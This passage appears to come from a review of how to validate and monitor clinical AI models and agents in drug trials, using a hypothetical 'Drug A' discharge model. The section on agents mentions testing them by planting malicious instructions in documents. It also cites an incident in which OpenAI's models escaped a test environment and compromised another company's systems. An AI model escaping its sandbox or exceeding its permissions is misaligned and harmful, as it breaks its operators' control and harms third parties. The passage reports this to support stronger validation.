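In silent running, also known as a silent trial or shadow mode, the model makes predictions from live data, but nobody who treats the patients sees them, so wrong predictions don't affect care. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstruction in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, or chance, on live patients. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from those in the development data. After they corrected for this, the area was 0.85 to 0.91 in two independent silent datasets.

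A silent run suits Drug A because all participants stay in hospital, where staff will see nearly every reaction, about 20 among 400 participants. If the model's performance had fallen to chance, as the kidney model's did, the confidence interval for its area under the curve would run from about 0.37 to 0.63, and the sponsor would notice at once. If laboratory values arrived after dosing for 60 participants, the true share of late values would probably be between 12% and 19%. But 20 reactions are too few to test the plan's limit on missed reactions, so the sponsor still needs the large test on stored data.

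When an endpoint such as survival takes years to observe, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier, correlated outcome in the silent trial, though the result is then only as reliable as the correlation.

Hiding the outputs also makes approval easier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in British hospitals. The hospitals' governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation because it didn't alter anyone's care. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must still decide whether the system is legally a medical device.

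*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow. A sponsor should therefore specify the model version, the length of the run and who could see the outputs, since a run isn't silent if a site coordinator could open the predictions.

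### Early supervised use

In the next stage, a few staff see the model's output, and someone records how they use it. For Drug A, the sponsor could show physicians the model's estimate, ask them to write down whether they would send the participant home, and keep everyone in hospital regardless. The sponsor could then see what physicians decide with the model's help and observe nearly every outcome, without adding any danger. However, physicians may take less care over a decision that has no effect.

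*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a supervised test of TrialGPT 2.0, a language-model system from the US National Institutes of Health that ranks trials for a given patient. From February to July 2026, a cancer board at the University of Illinois reviewed 27 patients. Clinicians searched for suitable trials in their usual way while the system searched separately, and the board then chose from both lists.

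The board recommended 54 trials. The system alone had found 37 of them, clinicians alone had found 9, and both had found the other 8. The number of patients with at least one recommendation rose from 11 to 21. However, the board chose only 45 of the system's 339 suggestions. It judged another 282 eligible but not worth recommending, often because a standard treatment seemed better or the patient was too frail.

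This comparison wasn't randomised, and clinicians who know that a computer is also searching may search less hard. The endpoint was also early, because Fang and colleagues didn't track whether these patients were contacted or enrolled. The ten patients who gained a recommendation may therefore not have joined a trial.

### The randomised test of AI-assisted screening

The best evidence that a language model can speed up recruitment comes from a randomised trial of RECTIFIER, a tool that checks the notes in a patient's health record against a trial's entry criteria (Unlu and colleagues, *JAMA*, February 2025). *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) summarises the earlier test on stored records, in which RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9% for eligibility, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for staff. RECTIFIER cost about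 11 cents per patient.

The randomised test took place inside COPILOT-HF, a heart-failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England. COPILOT-HF compares two ways of helping patients get recommended medicines through remote care, according to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*.

Unlu and colleagues randomised 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes the procedure. In the manual arm, staff read the charts. In the AI arm, RECTIFIER screened the charts first, and staff then quickly checked the patients it had marked eligible. Both arms had the same fixed period. Patient navigators phoned the eligible patients without knowing which arm they came from.

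The primary endpoint was the time until a patient was found eligible. The table combines figures from Mass General Brigham and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). The hazard ratios compare how quickly patients in the two arms reached each point.

| Result | AI-assisted | Manual | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) | 1.78 |
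| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) | 1.79 |

Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of eligible patients, so staff in the manual arm had probably missed, or not yet reached, roughly 170 of them. Similar shares of the patients whom staff confirmed as eligible went on to enrol, 7.6% in the AI arm and 6.7% in the manual arm, so the extra patients the tool found seem to have been no less suitable.

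Only 54 people enrolled, so the effect on enrolment is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two enrolment rates runs from 1.05 to 3.2. Unlu told Mass General Brigham that AI could almost halve the time to complete enrolment, but the true gain may be much smaller. Mass General Brigham reports no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the enrolled groups, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been significant.

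The study also did not measure how often RECTIFIER wrongly rejected eligible patients, because staff in the AI arm checked only the charts it accepted. The test covered only one trial in one health system. Unlu and two senior colleagues hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

A later randomised test, co-led by Ravi Parikh and published in *Nature Communications*, had a different result. Research staff prescreened the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, with or without a language model's help. Their accuracy was 76.5% with help and 71.1% without, but the average review took about 37 minutes either way. The test did not measure enrolment. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the model alone was less accurate than staff, that the study took place at a single centre, and that the company Mendel.ai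 funded it but had no role in the design or analysis.

The two trials used the model differently, which may explain why only one saved time. RECTIFIER screened out charts on its own, so staff never had to open them. In Parikh's trial, reviewers still read every chart, and the model improved their answers. A sponsor that wants both benefits faces a tradeoff, because the time savings came from people reading less, which also gives them fewer chances to catch the model's mistakes.

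### Choosing whom to randomise and what to measure

Randomising individual patients works well for screening, because reviewing one chart hardly affects how a reviewer handles the next. It can also work for alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which physicians received a warning if an AI reading of the patient's electrocardiogram predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI arm died, compared with 4.3% in the control arm.

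It works less well when the model teaches the clinician something. A physician who has seen that the Drug A model worries about raised liver enzymes will look at the enzymes of the next participant too, even if that participant is in the control arm. The sponsor can avoid this by randomising physicians or hospitals, but that takes more participants, because patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes. The required number rises by a factor of

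1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of participants per physician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 participants per physician and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial has to be almost twice as large.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised clinicians for this reason. Their trial studied routine care at 16 Kenyan clinics rather than a new drug, but it is one of the largest randomised tests of a language model in medical practice. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use the record system with or without a language model's advice. Experts judged the primary endpoint, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

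Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The adjustment matters because randomising clinicians left the clinics' patients unevenly split between the arms. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI arm and 24 to the control arm.

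Reviewers who judged the same trial's records found clear improvements in diagnoses, notes and treatment plans. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints close to the model's work, which are easier to attribute to it, and endpoints such as death, which matter more but depend on many other things. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

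The same difficulty arises with Drug A. The sponsor tolerates one reaction at home per 400 participants, or 0.25%. If it relies on the model for 400 people and none reacts at home, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. To rule out a rate above 0.25%, it would need about 1,200 participants without a single reaction at home. Even a model that misses only 2% of reactors would have a 30% chance of that result. A randomised comparison could measure the nights saved with far fewer people, but the evidence on missed reactions has to come mainly from stored data and silent running.

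### Treating the person and the model as one system

When a physician makes the final decision, two rates determine how many reactors go home:

reactors sent home = model's misses × share the physician fails to correct + model's correct warnings × share the physician wrongly overrules.

Over-reliance raises the share of the model's wrong outputs that physicians accept, and excessive distrust raises the share of its correct outputs that they reject. The overall rate at which physicians agree with the model can't separate these two problems.

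In practice, people rely on AI models both too much and too little. In Parikh's test, reviewers relied too much on the model for some entry criteria, which limited the gain in accuracy. The Kenyan clinicians more often relied on their model too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. Improving the model would have done little for patients whose clinicians didn't act on advice that was already good.

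A person and a model working together don't always do better than either would alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which teams achieved this less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other, as in RECTIFIER.

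Fang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 900 patient-trial pairs, drawn from 100 past patients and nine cancer trials. Two clinicians reviewed every pair, each with the system's help for half the patients and without it for the other half. Their answers matched the reference labels 94.0% of the time with help and 94.2% without, while the system alone matched 89.0%. The clinicians' own reviews helped set those labels, so the comparison favours them over the system.

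Overall accuracy hardly changed with help, but the mix of errors did. The number of unsuitable trials that clinicians strongly recommended fell from 14 to 1, while the number of suitable trials they dismissed rose from 2 to 4. Dismissing a suitable trial was the rarer error here, but it is harder to notice because nobody follows up a trial that the patient never heard about. Decision time fell from 130 to 58 seconds per patient, excluding the time spent reading the patient's history.

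Another way to divide the work is to have people judge only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a test of this approach on 1,597 possible events from DELIVER, a completed heart-failure trial. The model referred 16% of them to human reviewers, and the combined verdicts matched the original committee's 91% of the time. The drug's estimated effect was almost unchanged, with a hazard ratio of 0.76 compared with 0.77. But reviewers can't correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because those cases are never referred to them. Even if the reviewers matched the committee on every referred case, the model's verdicts differed from the committee's in about 11% of the cases that nobody reviewed.

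A sponsor can also test the team with a deliberately wrong model, as Chen and colleagues did with spinal X-rays. For Drug A, the sponsor should run this test on past records, where a physician who trusts a false low rating can't hurt anyone.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The framework from van der Schaar and colleagues requires sponsors to validate clinical interpretability, which they consider critical for models to be "trusted and actionable". Similarly, clinical professionals interviewed by Hassan and colleagues, whose work is cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, regarded the ability to understand and override a model's conclusion as an essential safety feature.

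These interviews show what clinicians want, but not whether explanations improve their decisions. The trials in this section don't show that either, because they compare people who have the whole tool with people who don't. Clinicians who used TrialGPT 2.0, which lists the reasons for and against each trial and any missing information, made fewer serious errors. Fang and colleagues would have needed a third group, shown only the ratings, to test whether the reasons helped.

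Their cancer-board test suggests another safeguard, which is to have clinicians run their own search for trials. For three patients, all the final recommendations came from clinicians alone. In one of these cases, the system had ruled out a trial for untreated patients because the record mentioned chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the tumour was effectively untreated. Because they had found the trial themselves, they didn't depend on the system's explanation to catch the error.

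An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose that, without explanations, physicians correct half of the Drug A model's misses and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct warnings. With explanations, they trust the model more, so they correct only 30% of its misses but overrule 1% of its correct warnings. The table shows how many of 200 reactors they would send home in each case.

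| | Model misses 4 reactors | Model misses 80 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | about 12 | 46 |
| With explanations | about 5 | about 57 |

Explanations improve results when the model performs well and worsen them when it fails, which is when the physician's review matters most. "Trusted and actionable" is therefore the wrong standard for interpretability. A sponsor should show physicians both correct and incorrect outputs, include explanations with a random half, and measure how often physicians accept incorrect outputs and reject correct ones. If explanations make no difference, the sponsor loses little by leaving them off the physicians' screen, though auditors may still need them.

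### Agents that plan and use tools

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps, retrieving information and using other software. Suppose an agent runs the Drug A procedure by looking up each participant's laboratory values, giving them to the model and arranging the discharge. When one result is late, the agent uses the value from the screening visit three weeks earlier. The model returns "low risk", and nothing in the rating shows that the value was old. Most participants don't react, so this one will probably be fine, and a test that only compares ratings with outcomes would then count the case as a success.

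Small error rates also accumulate. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete the whole task without error only 82% of the time.

Published tests of such systems in trials are still early. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* presents a system that emails the investigator when a patient's eligibility is unclear and uses the reply to reclassify the patient. Its developers tested it on synthetic cases. In *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe their framework for Taiwan as a proposal that nobody has yet validated or used.

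The most detailed proposal for validating agents is *VITAL*, published in November 2026 by Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, mostly from the drug maker AstraZeneca, the research contractor IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA. They based the framework on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts. They also compared existing regulations and standards, and found that these cover data, documentation and change control fairly well but contain little on limiting an agent's autonomy or reconstructing what it did.

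VITAL has four layers:

1. Frame the context and risk: state what the agent is for, which data it may use and which actions it must not take.
2. Establish controls: limit the agent's permissions, log its actions and assign responsibility, among eight requirements.
3. Validate behaviour: test its planning, tool use, retrieval, coordination with other agents and interaction with people.
4. Document the evidence, in proportion to the risk.

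The third layer differs most from ordinary validation because it covers the agent's sequence of steps as well as its final output. In the Drug A case, a reviewer would read the agent's log and see the date of the laboratory value. Testers would also repeat runs, withhold data, plant malicious instructions in documents and check whether the agent exceeds its permissions. Burugupalli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human oversight. A person who approves the final recommendation can't catch an earlier omission that the screen doesn't show, so the sponsor has to test whether reviewers see enough information in time to stop a mistake.

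The risk rating starts from a ladder of ten levels.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Finds a passage in the protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Describes patterns | Notes that the schedule is demanding |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classifies feasibility by set thresholds |
| 5 | Recommends | Ranks possible endpoints |
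| 6 | Recommends using context | Ranks sites by capacity and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings |
| 9 | Balances several goals | Weighs cost, speed and risk in monitoring |
| 10 | Changes its own behaviour | Updates its own scoring rules |

The level should reflect what the agent could do if its controls failed, not only what its instructions allow. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an internal security test in which OpenAI's models escaped the test environment through a flaw in a proxy server and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They conclude that the test environment needs validating too.

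Assessors then multiply the level by three factors:

risk = level × reversibility × transparency × patient impact.

The first two factors range from 1 to 1.5, and patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. A score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. An agent that discharged Drug A participants by itself might score 7 × 1.5 × 1 × 3 = 31.5, which is very high. Another rule would raise its rating to critical because it acts on its own and a mistake could directly harm a patient.

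Burugupalli and colleagues applied VITAL to four uses. The first two in the table are real AstraZeneca systems, and the others are illustrative examples. The last column shows each use's category when they chose milder multipliers.

| Use | Score | Category | With milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing who has a disease and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | Moderate |
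| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Forecasting enrolment and proposing remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Moderate |
| Weighing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | High |

Three of the four categories change with the multipliers, which Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge are illustrative and not derived from data. The results depend as much on the assessor's judgement. If a second assessor put the disease-analysis agent at level 7 instead of 8, its score would be 8.75 and it would need less evidence. VITAL has not yet been shown to give the same rating when different assessors use it, or to catch more failures than existing methods.

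Burugupalli and colleagues plan to test the framework over 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. Possible endpoints include agreement between independent assessors, the time to reach a decision and the share of predefined failures that the tests detect. They also propose changing a system in known ways to see whether assessors who don't know the expected result raise or lower the rating appropriately. Both companies helped to write the framework, so a test at other organisations would be more convincing.

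### The FDA's proposed pilot

The FDA has proposed a pilot programme to evaluate how AI can improve early-phase trials. According to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, commenters from industry and universities asked the agency to explain the pilot's objectives and plans. They also wanted a governance structure with specific metrics and goals, and suggested that the FDA consider aligning its approach with other regulators. This pilot is separate from the Expedited Investigational New Drug pilot, on which FDA (2026) requested comments in June, and which would pair sponsors with research institutions to bring drugs into first human trials sooner.

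Early-phase trials are small, so what the AI pilot can establish depends largely on the metrics chosen. In a trial of Drug A with 30 participants, one or two would have a reaction on average. That is too few to estimate reliably how many reactions the model misses, but the trial could show that laboratory values arrive too late or that physicians ignore the model.

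## Using validation results to revise the model

The early Drug A model missed 10 of 100 reactors, and its predicted risks were about half what they should have been. The FDA's draft allows five responses to such a failure, from adding other evidence to rejecting the context of use, but it doesn't match them to particular faults. A sponsor could therefore spend months retraining a model when the problem was that laboratory results arrived after dosing.

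The table pairs faults from the earlier tests with the smallest change likely to correct each one.

| Fault | Smallest repair | Ranking of participants |
|---|---|---|
| A higher dose raises everyone's risk by the same factor | Shift the intercept | Unchanged |
| Predictions are too extreme because of overfitting | Rescale the slope and intercept | Unchanged |
| The same predictors matter more or less than before | Refit their weights | Changes |
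| Risks are wrong for people with reduced kidney function | Add kidney function as a predictor | Changes |
| The model's structure can't capture the pattern | Retrain with a different structure | Changes |
| A laboratory value arrives too late | Drop it, or dose later | Changes if dropped |
| Too few people over 75 in the test | Keep them in hospital, or test more of them | Unchanged |

### Recalibrating before retraining

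The simplest repairs leave the model alone and adjust its output:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk).

To shift the intercept, the analyst fixes *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*. For Drug A, the average risk has to rise from 2.5% to 5%, and logit(0.05) − logit(0.025) = −2.94 + 3.66 = 0.72. Adding 0.72 to a participant's log-odds multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.05. Using log-odds keeps every result between 0% and 100%, whereas doubling a 60% risk would give 120%.

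The 0.72 is approximate because the shift applies to each participant's risk, not to the average risk. It roughly doubles a risk of 0.1% but raises a risk of 17.6% only to 30.6%. For the four groups in the early test, it predicts 91 reactions, but 100 occurred. The shift that gives 100 is about 0.83, which is the calibration intercept from the earlier analysis.

Because everyone's log-odds rise by the same amount, their ranking by predicted risk doesn't change and the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.93. The 1% rule would now keep everyone whose old predicted risk was above about 0.44%. That would cut the misses from 10 to at most 2, but would probably send home slightly fewer than half of the participants, too few for the plan. The sponsor could therefore still need a model that ranks participants better, even after making the predicted risks correct on average.

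Rescaling the slope corrects predictions that are too extreme. If the analyst finds an intercept *a* = −1.0 and a slope *b* = 0.7, a predicted risk of 20% falls to 12% and one of 0.5% rises to 0.9%. The analyst has to estimate the two numbers together, because the correct intercept depends on the slope.

The wrong repair can make individual predictions worse. When the preventive medicine cut the risk for people with raised liver enzymes from 17% to 1%, the model predicted 100 reactions, but 20 occurred. Shifting the intercept could correct the total, but the predicted risk would then be about 0.2% for people with normal enzymes and about 3.5% for people with raised enzymes, although the true risk is 1% in both groups. The model needs an input that records whether each person received the medicine.

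Larger repairs also need more data. With only 20 reactions in a 400-person trial, even the intercept shift is uncertain. If the best estimate multiplied the odds by 2.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 3.8. Refitting ten weights to 20 reactions would mostly capture noise. A sponsor with so little data can shift the intercept, or refit the weights with a penalty for moving far from their old values.

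### Why a revised model needs new test data

The 0.83 came from the records of the 2,000 test participants, so those records are now development data. If the model were tested on the same people again, the predicted and observed totals would match, whatever happens in the next trial.

Even when a sponsor tests every revision on new data, the chance of wrongly passing at least one grows with the number of revisions. Suppose a sponsor makes 20 revisions, none of them good enough, and tests each on different participants with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, the same as for 20 subgroup tests. The sponsor therefore has to count its attempts even if it collects new data for each one.

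If the team tests all 20 revisions on the same participants, the tests are not independent. Unusually easy participants make every version look better, so if the team had fixed all the revisions in advance, the chance of a false success would usually be below the 64% for independent tests. But developers tend to look at a version's errors before revising it. If a version misses 5 of 200 reactors, one more than the plan allows, they can add a rule that keeps anyone with one missed reactor's unusual blood values in hospital. The new version passes, but the rule makes almost no difference in the next trial.

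Large medical test sets are expensive, so statisticians have looked for safe ways to reuse them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats the revisions as a series of hypothesis tests that share one error allowance. The simplest approach is to divide a 5% allowance equally among the planned revisions. The table applies this to a test with 200 reactors.

| Versions the sponsor may test | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 2% passes a given test |
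|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 3 | 43% |
| 20 | 2 | 24% |

If the developers learn only that a version failed, and stop at the first success, the chance of approving any inadequate version stays below 5%, but good versions fail more often. The methods in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* waste less of this 5% error allowance, because an approved version's share is added to later tests. In the paper's experiments, they approved more of the acceptable revisions than existing methods did, while still protecting against overfitting to the test data.

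*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method that lets developers learn more from test data than whether a model passed or failed. The developers never see the test data. A program compares the model's score on the development data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the test participants. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. Cross-validation and the bootstrap don't provide this protection, because the analyst still uses the same data to choose the predictors and to judge the finished model.

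The method works better for large datasets than for a test like Drug A's. Under the plan, the model can pass or fail depending on whether it misses 4 or 5 of 200 reactors, and noise large enough to hide one person's result would also hide that difference. Developers also can't examine the missed reactors individually, which is often how they discover that a site entered creatinine in the wrong units. No method of reusing old data can make them resemble data from a trial with a new dose.

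Similar savings may be possible when the test is a randomised trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes that a trial of an updated model reuse data from participants in the previous version's trial for whom both versions would have led to the same care. The two trials' populations must be exchangeable, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. Clinicians must also follow the two versions' advice to a similar extent, and staff must measure the shared inputs in the same way. Researchers can partly check the last two conditions if the first trial recorded override rates and treatment times.

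### Changing versions during a trial

A new version of a model that scores an endpoint may score the same patient differently. Suppose version 2 rates everyone's symptoms 1 point lower than version 1. If the trial always assigns equal numbers to Drug A and placebo, and the sponsor switches versions for everyone on the same day, the change affects both arms about equally and mostly cancels out when they are compared.

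If version 2 of a model scores symptoms 1 point lower than version 1, the difference doesn't cancel out when the proportion of participants assigned to each arm changes along with the version. Suppose version 1 scores the first 200 participants, with 100 in each arm, and version 2 scores the next 200, with 150 on Drug A and 50 on placebo. Version 2 then scores 60% of the Drug A arm but only 33% of the placebo arm, so a drug with no effect appears to lower symptoms by 0.27 points. In a trial with no control arm, if version 1 scored everyone at the start and version 2 scored everyone at the end, the full 1-point difference would look like a benefit of the drug.

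The sponsor has three main ways to avoid this.

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock one version until the trial ends | Everyone gets the same measurement | Known faults remain |
| Rescore everyone with one final version | Everyone gets the same, improved measurement | Needs stored inputs; can't undo decisions |
| Switch versions at a planned point | Later participants benefit | Analysts must separate the effect of the version from other changes |

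Models that measure an endpoint are usually locked, as with AIM-NASH. Locking a safety model must not require staff to keep using a version they know to be dangerous. If the Drug A model starts missing patients who react to the drug, the sponsor can suspend it and keep everyone in hospital without changing its parameters.

Rescoring with the revised model works well for stored scans and slides. The sponsor should choose the final version before anyone learns which participants took the drug. Otherwise, the sponsor could pick whichever version makes the drug look better. Rescoring works less well for decisions about participants' care, because the revised model can identify those it would have kept in hospital only after they have gone home.

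A planned switch between model versions needs a period in which both versions score the same participants, so that analysts can measure how their scores differ. They can then compare Drug A with placebo separately among the participants scored by each version, and combine the two results. In the example above, this would remove the 0.27-point error.

It is harder to find out whether the new version improves patients' outcomes. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of a sepsis model that a hospital introduces in January and recalibrates in June. Comparing deaths before and after June would mix the effect of the update with the effects of anything else that changed over those months. One of their remedies is the parametric g-formula, in which analysts model how patients' conditions and outcomes develop, then simulate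 what would have happened if the January version had stayed in place. The estimate is reliable only if those models are accurate. Fosset and colleagues also suggest testing each new version as an arm of a platform trial, which can add and drop arms under a single protocol. Randomising patients between the versions gives stronger evidence because both versions run during the same months.

Revising a model during a trial also raises an ethical problem. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* points out that an update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. For Drug A, the sponsor could run the new version without acting on its output, while the old version, or the default night in hospital, continues to determine care.

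### The case for continuous learning

Some researchers think freezing the model is a mistake. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose "dynamic deployment", in which a model keeps learning from new data, outcomes and users' feedback while staff continuously monitor the whole system. They mainly have large language models in mind.

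They argue that a system can still change after its model is frozen, because users learn new habits, the mix of patients shifts, and a language model's behaviour changes with its prompts even when its parameters don't. They also argue that testing one fixed version at a time is too slow. By 2024, a review had found only 86 randomised trials of machine-learning interventions worldwide, and hospitals seldom update the frozen models they use.

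Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent in early drug trials, the continual reassessment method, which is more than 30 years old. In this method, a statistical model re-estimates each dose's toxicity after every few patients, and the estimates are used to choose the next dose. However, the model usually has only one or two parameters, and its updating rule is fixed before the trial. Statisticians can therefore simulate thousands of trials in advance to see how often it would choose a dangerous dose. Similar simulations would be less reliable for a language model that learns from doctors' comments.

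Van der Schaar and colleagues, who advocate digital twins, similarly describe twins that "evolve in real time" and become more accurate with continuous updating as more varied patients take a new drug. Such updating is easier to defend after approval than during the trial on which approval depends. If a twin is updated with data from a trial's early participants and then used in place of later control patients, it can reproduce the early participants' chance peculiarities, as the virtual patients in the aspirin trial did.

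Locking a model keeps its validation results applicable to the version in use. If the Drug A model misses 4 of 200 reactors and then changes every week, that figure describes a version no longer in use. An inspector also can't reproduce a decision unless the sponsor has kept every intermediate version.

Rosenthal and colleagues accept limits on continual learning that would exclude many of its possible uses in drug trials. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in high-risk uses and in fully autonomous systems, and that highly predictable tasks such as image-based diagnosis have less to gain from it. The first limit applies to the Drug A model that decides alone, which is both high-risk and autonomous, and the second applies to AIM-NASH, which reads images. Their case is stronger for tools such as one that drafts notes, where a person can check each output and an early mistake doesn't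 distort the comparison between trial arms.

### Monitoring and triggers for revalidation

A locked model still needs monitoring because the trial around it changes. EMA's principles call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA's draft also calls for plans that specify the performance measures, how often staff will check them, and what will trigger a new test. However, the FDA wrote that part mainly for drug manufacturing. For agents, VITAL also links the evidence to triggers for revalidation.

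Fosset and colleagues separate monitoring a model's performance from monitoring patients' outcomes, because either can deteriorate without the other. Outcomes may worsen while the model remains accurate if tired staff stop acting on its alerts. The model's accuracy may also fall without harming anyone if clinicians have learned to ignore its bad predictions.

Some signals also arrive much sooner than others. The Drug A sponsor can check every day for missing or impossible laboratory values. If the model is expected to send home 55% of participants but sends home only 40 of the first 100, a number that low would occur by chance only about one time in 500. The sponsor can then look for a changed laboratory method without waiting for a reaction.

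Reactions at home are a slower signal, and any rule for responding to them involves a compromise. The plan allows an average of one such reaction per 400 participants. The table shows how often two possible rules would suspend the model during a 400-participant trial.

| Rule | Model at the tolerated limit (1 reaction at home expected) | Model four times worse (4 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend after the second reaction at home | 26% | 91% |
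| Suspend after the third | 8% | 76% |

For a life-threatening reaction, the extra false alarms under the stricter rule are probably worth accepting, since each one leads only to nights in hospital. The sponsor might even suspend the model after the first reaction at home. A model at the tolerated limit would then be suspended in 63% of trials.

A change in medical definitions should also trigger revalidation, even if the patients and equipment stay the same. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis in terms of organ dysfunction. Fosset and colleagues report that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one.

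In one worked example of a full response, a hospital's sepsis model loses calibration in people aged 70 or over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group and finds that a workflow change has altered when the model's inputs arrive. Engineers recalibrate the model, test it silently for seven days and switch the alerts back on.

The early pause is sensible, but recalibrating the model is a questionable repair. If late inputs caused the error, restoring their timing would remove the cause, while a recalibrated model will be wrong again when the workflow changes back. A seven-day silent run is also too short for rare outcomes. If the Drug A trial doses ten participants a week, the run would include an average of 0.5 reactions.

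### Change control plans

Device regulators have a formal method for approving revisions in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can include a plan for future changes when applying to sell the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A 2022 law provides the legal basis.

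The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing an update. The impact assessment compares the benefits with the risks, both for each change and for all the changes together.

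The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the Drug A sponsor let each version's miss rate for reactors be up to one percentage point higher than its predecessor's, four revisions could raise the rate from 2% to 6% without any of them exceeding the limit. Only a comparison with the original would show the full increase.

If a version fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may test again if an analysis shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable, but the maker does the analysis itself, and a team that wants to pass can usually find something unusual about a failed test. The FDA also asks makers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about the data, and whether they have criteria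 for returning to an earlier version.

The agency also asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell people if the difference is clinically meaningful. This is particularly relevant to trials because a rerun might show that some participants enrolled using the old version didn't meet the entry criteria. The sponsor should decide beforehand whether to inform the investigators and how to analyse those participants' data. Removing them after seeing their outcomes could bias the result.

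These plans apply to devices that need marketing authorisation, so a drug sponsor can't use one to avoid other approvals if its model isn't such a device. The sponsor can still put the same content in the trial protocol and discuss it with the agency. For Drug A, the protocol could allow an intercept shift when a laboratory changes its method, if paired blood samples support the shift. Adding a predictor would require a new test with 200 reactors, and a new population would require a new context of use.

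### When acting on a prediction prevents the outcome

A model's usefulness can cause a false alarm during monitoring, as when the preventive medicine lowered the Drug A model's measured sensitivity. A sponsor who saw only the lower sensitivity might retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

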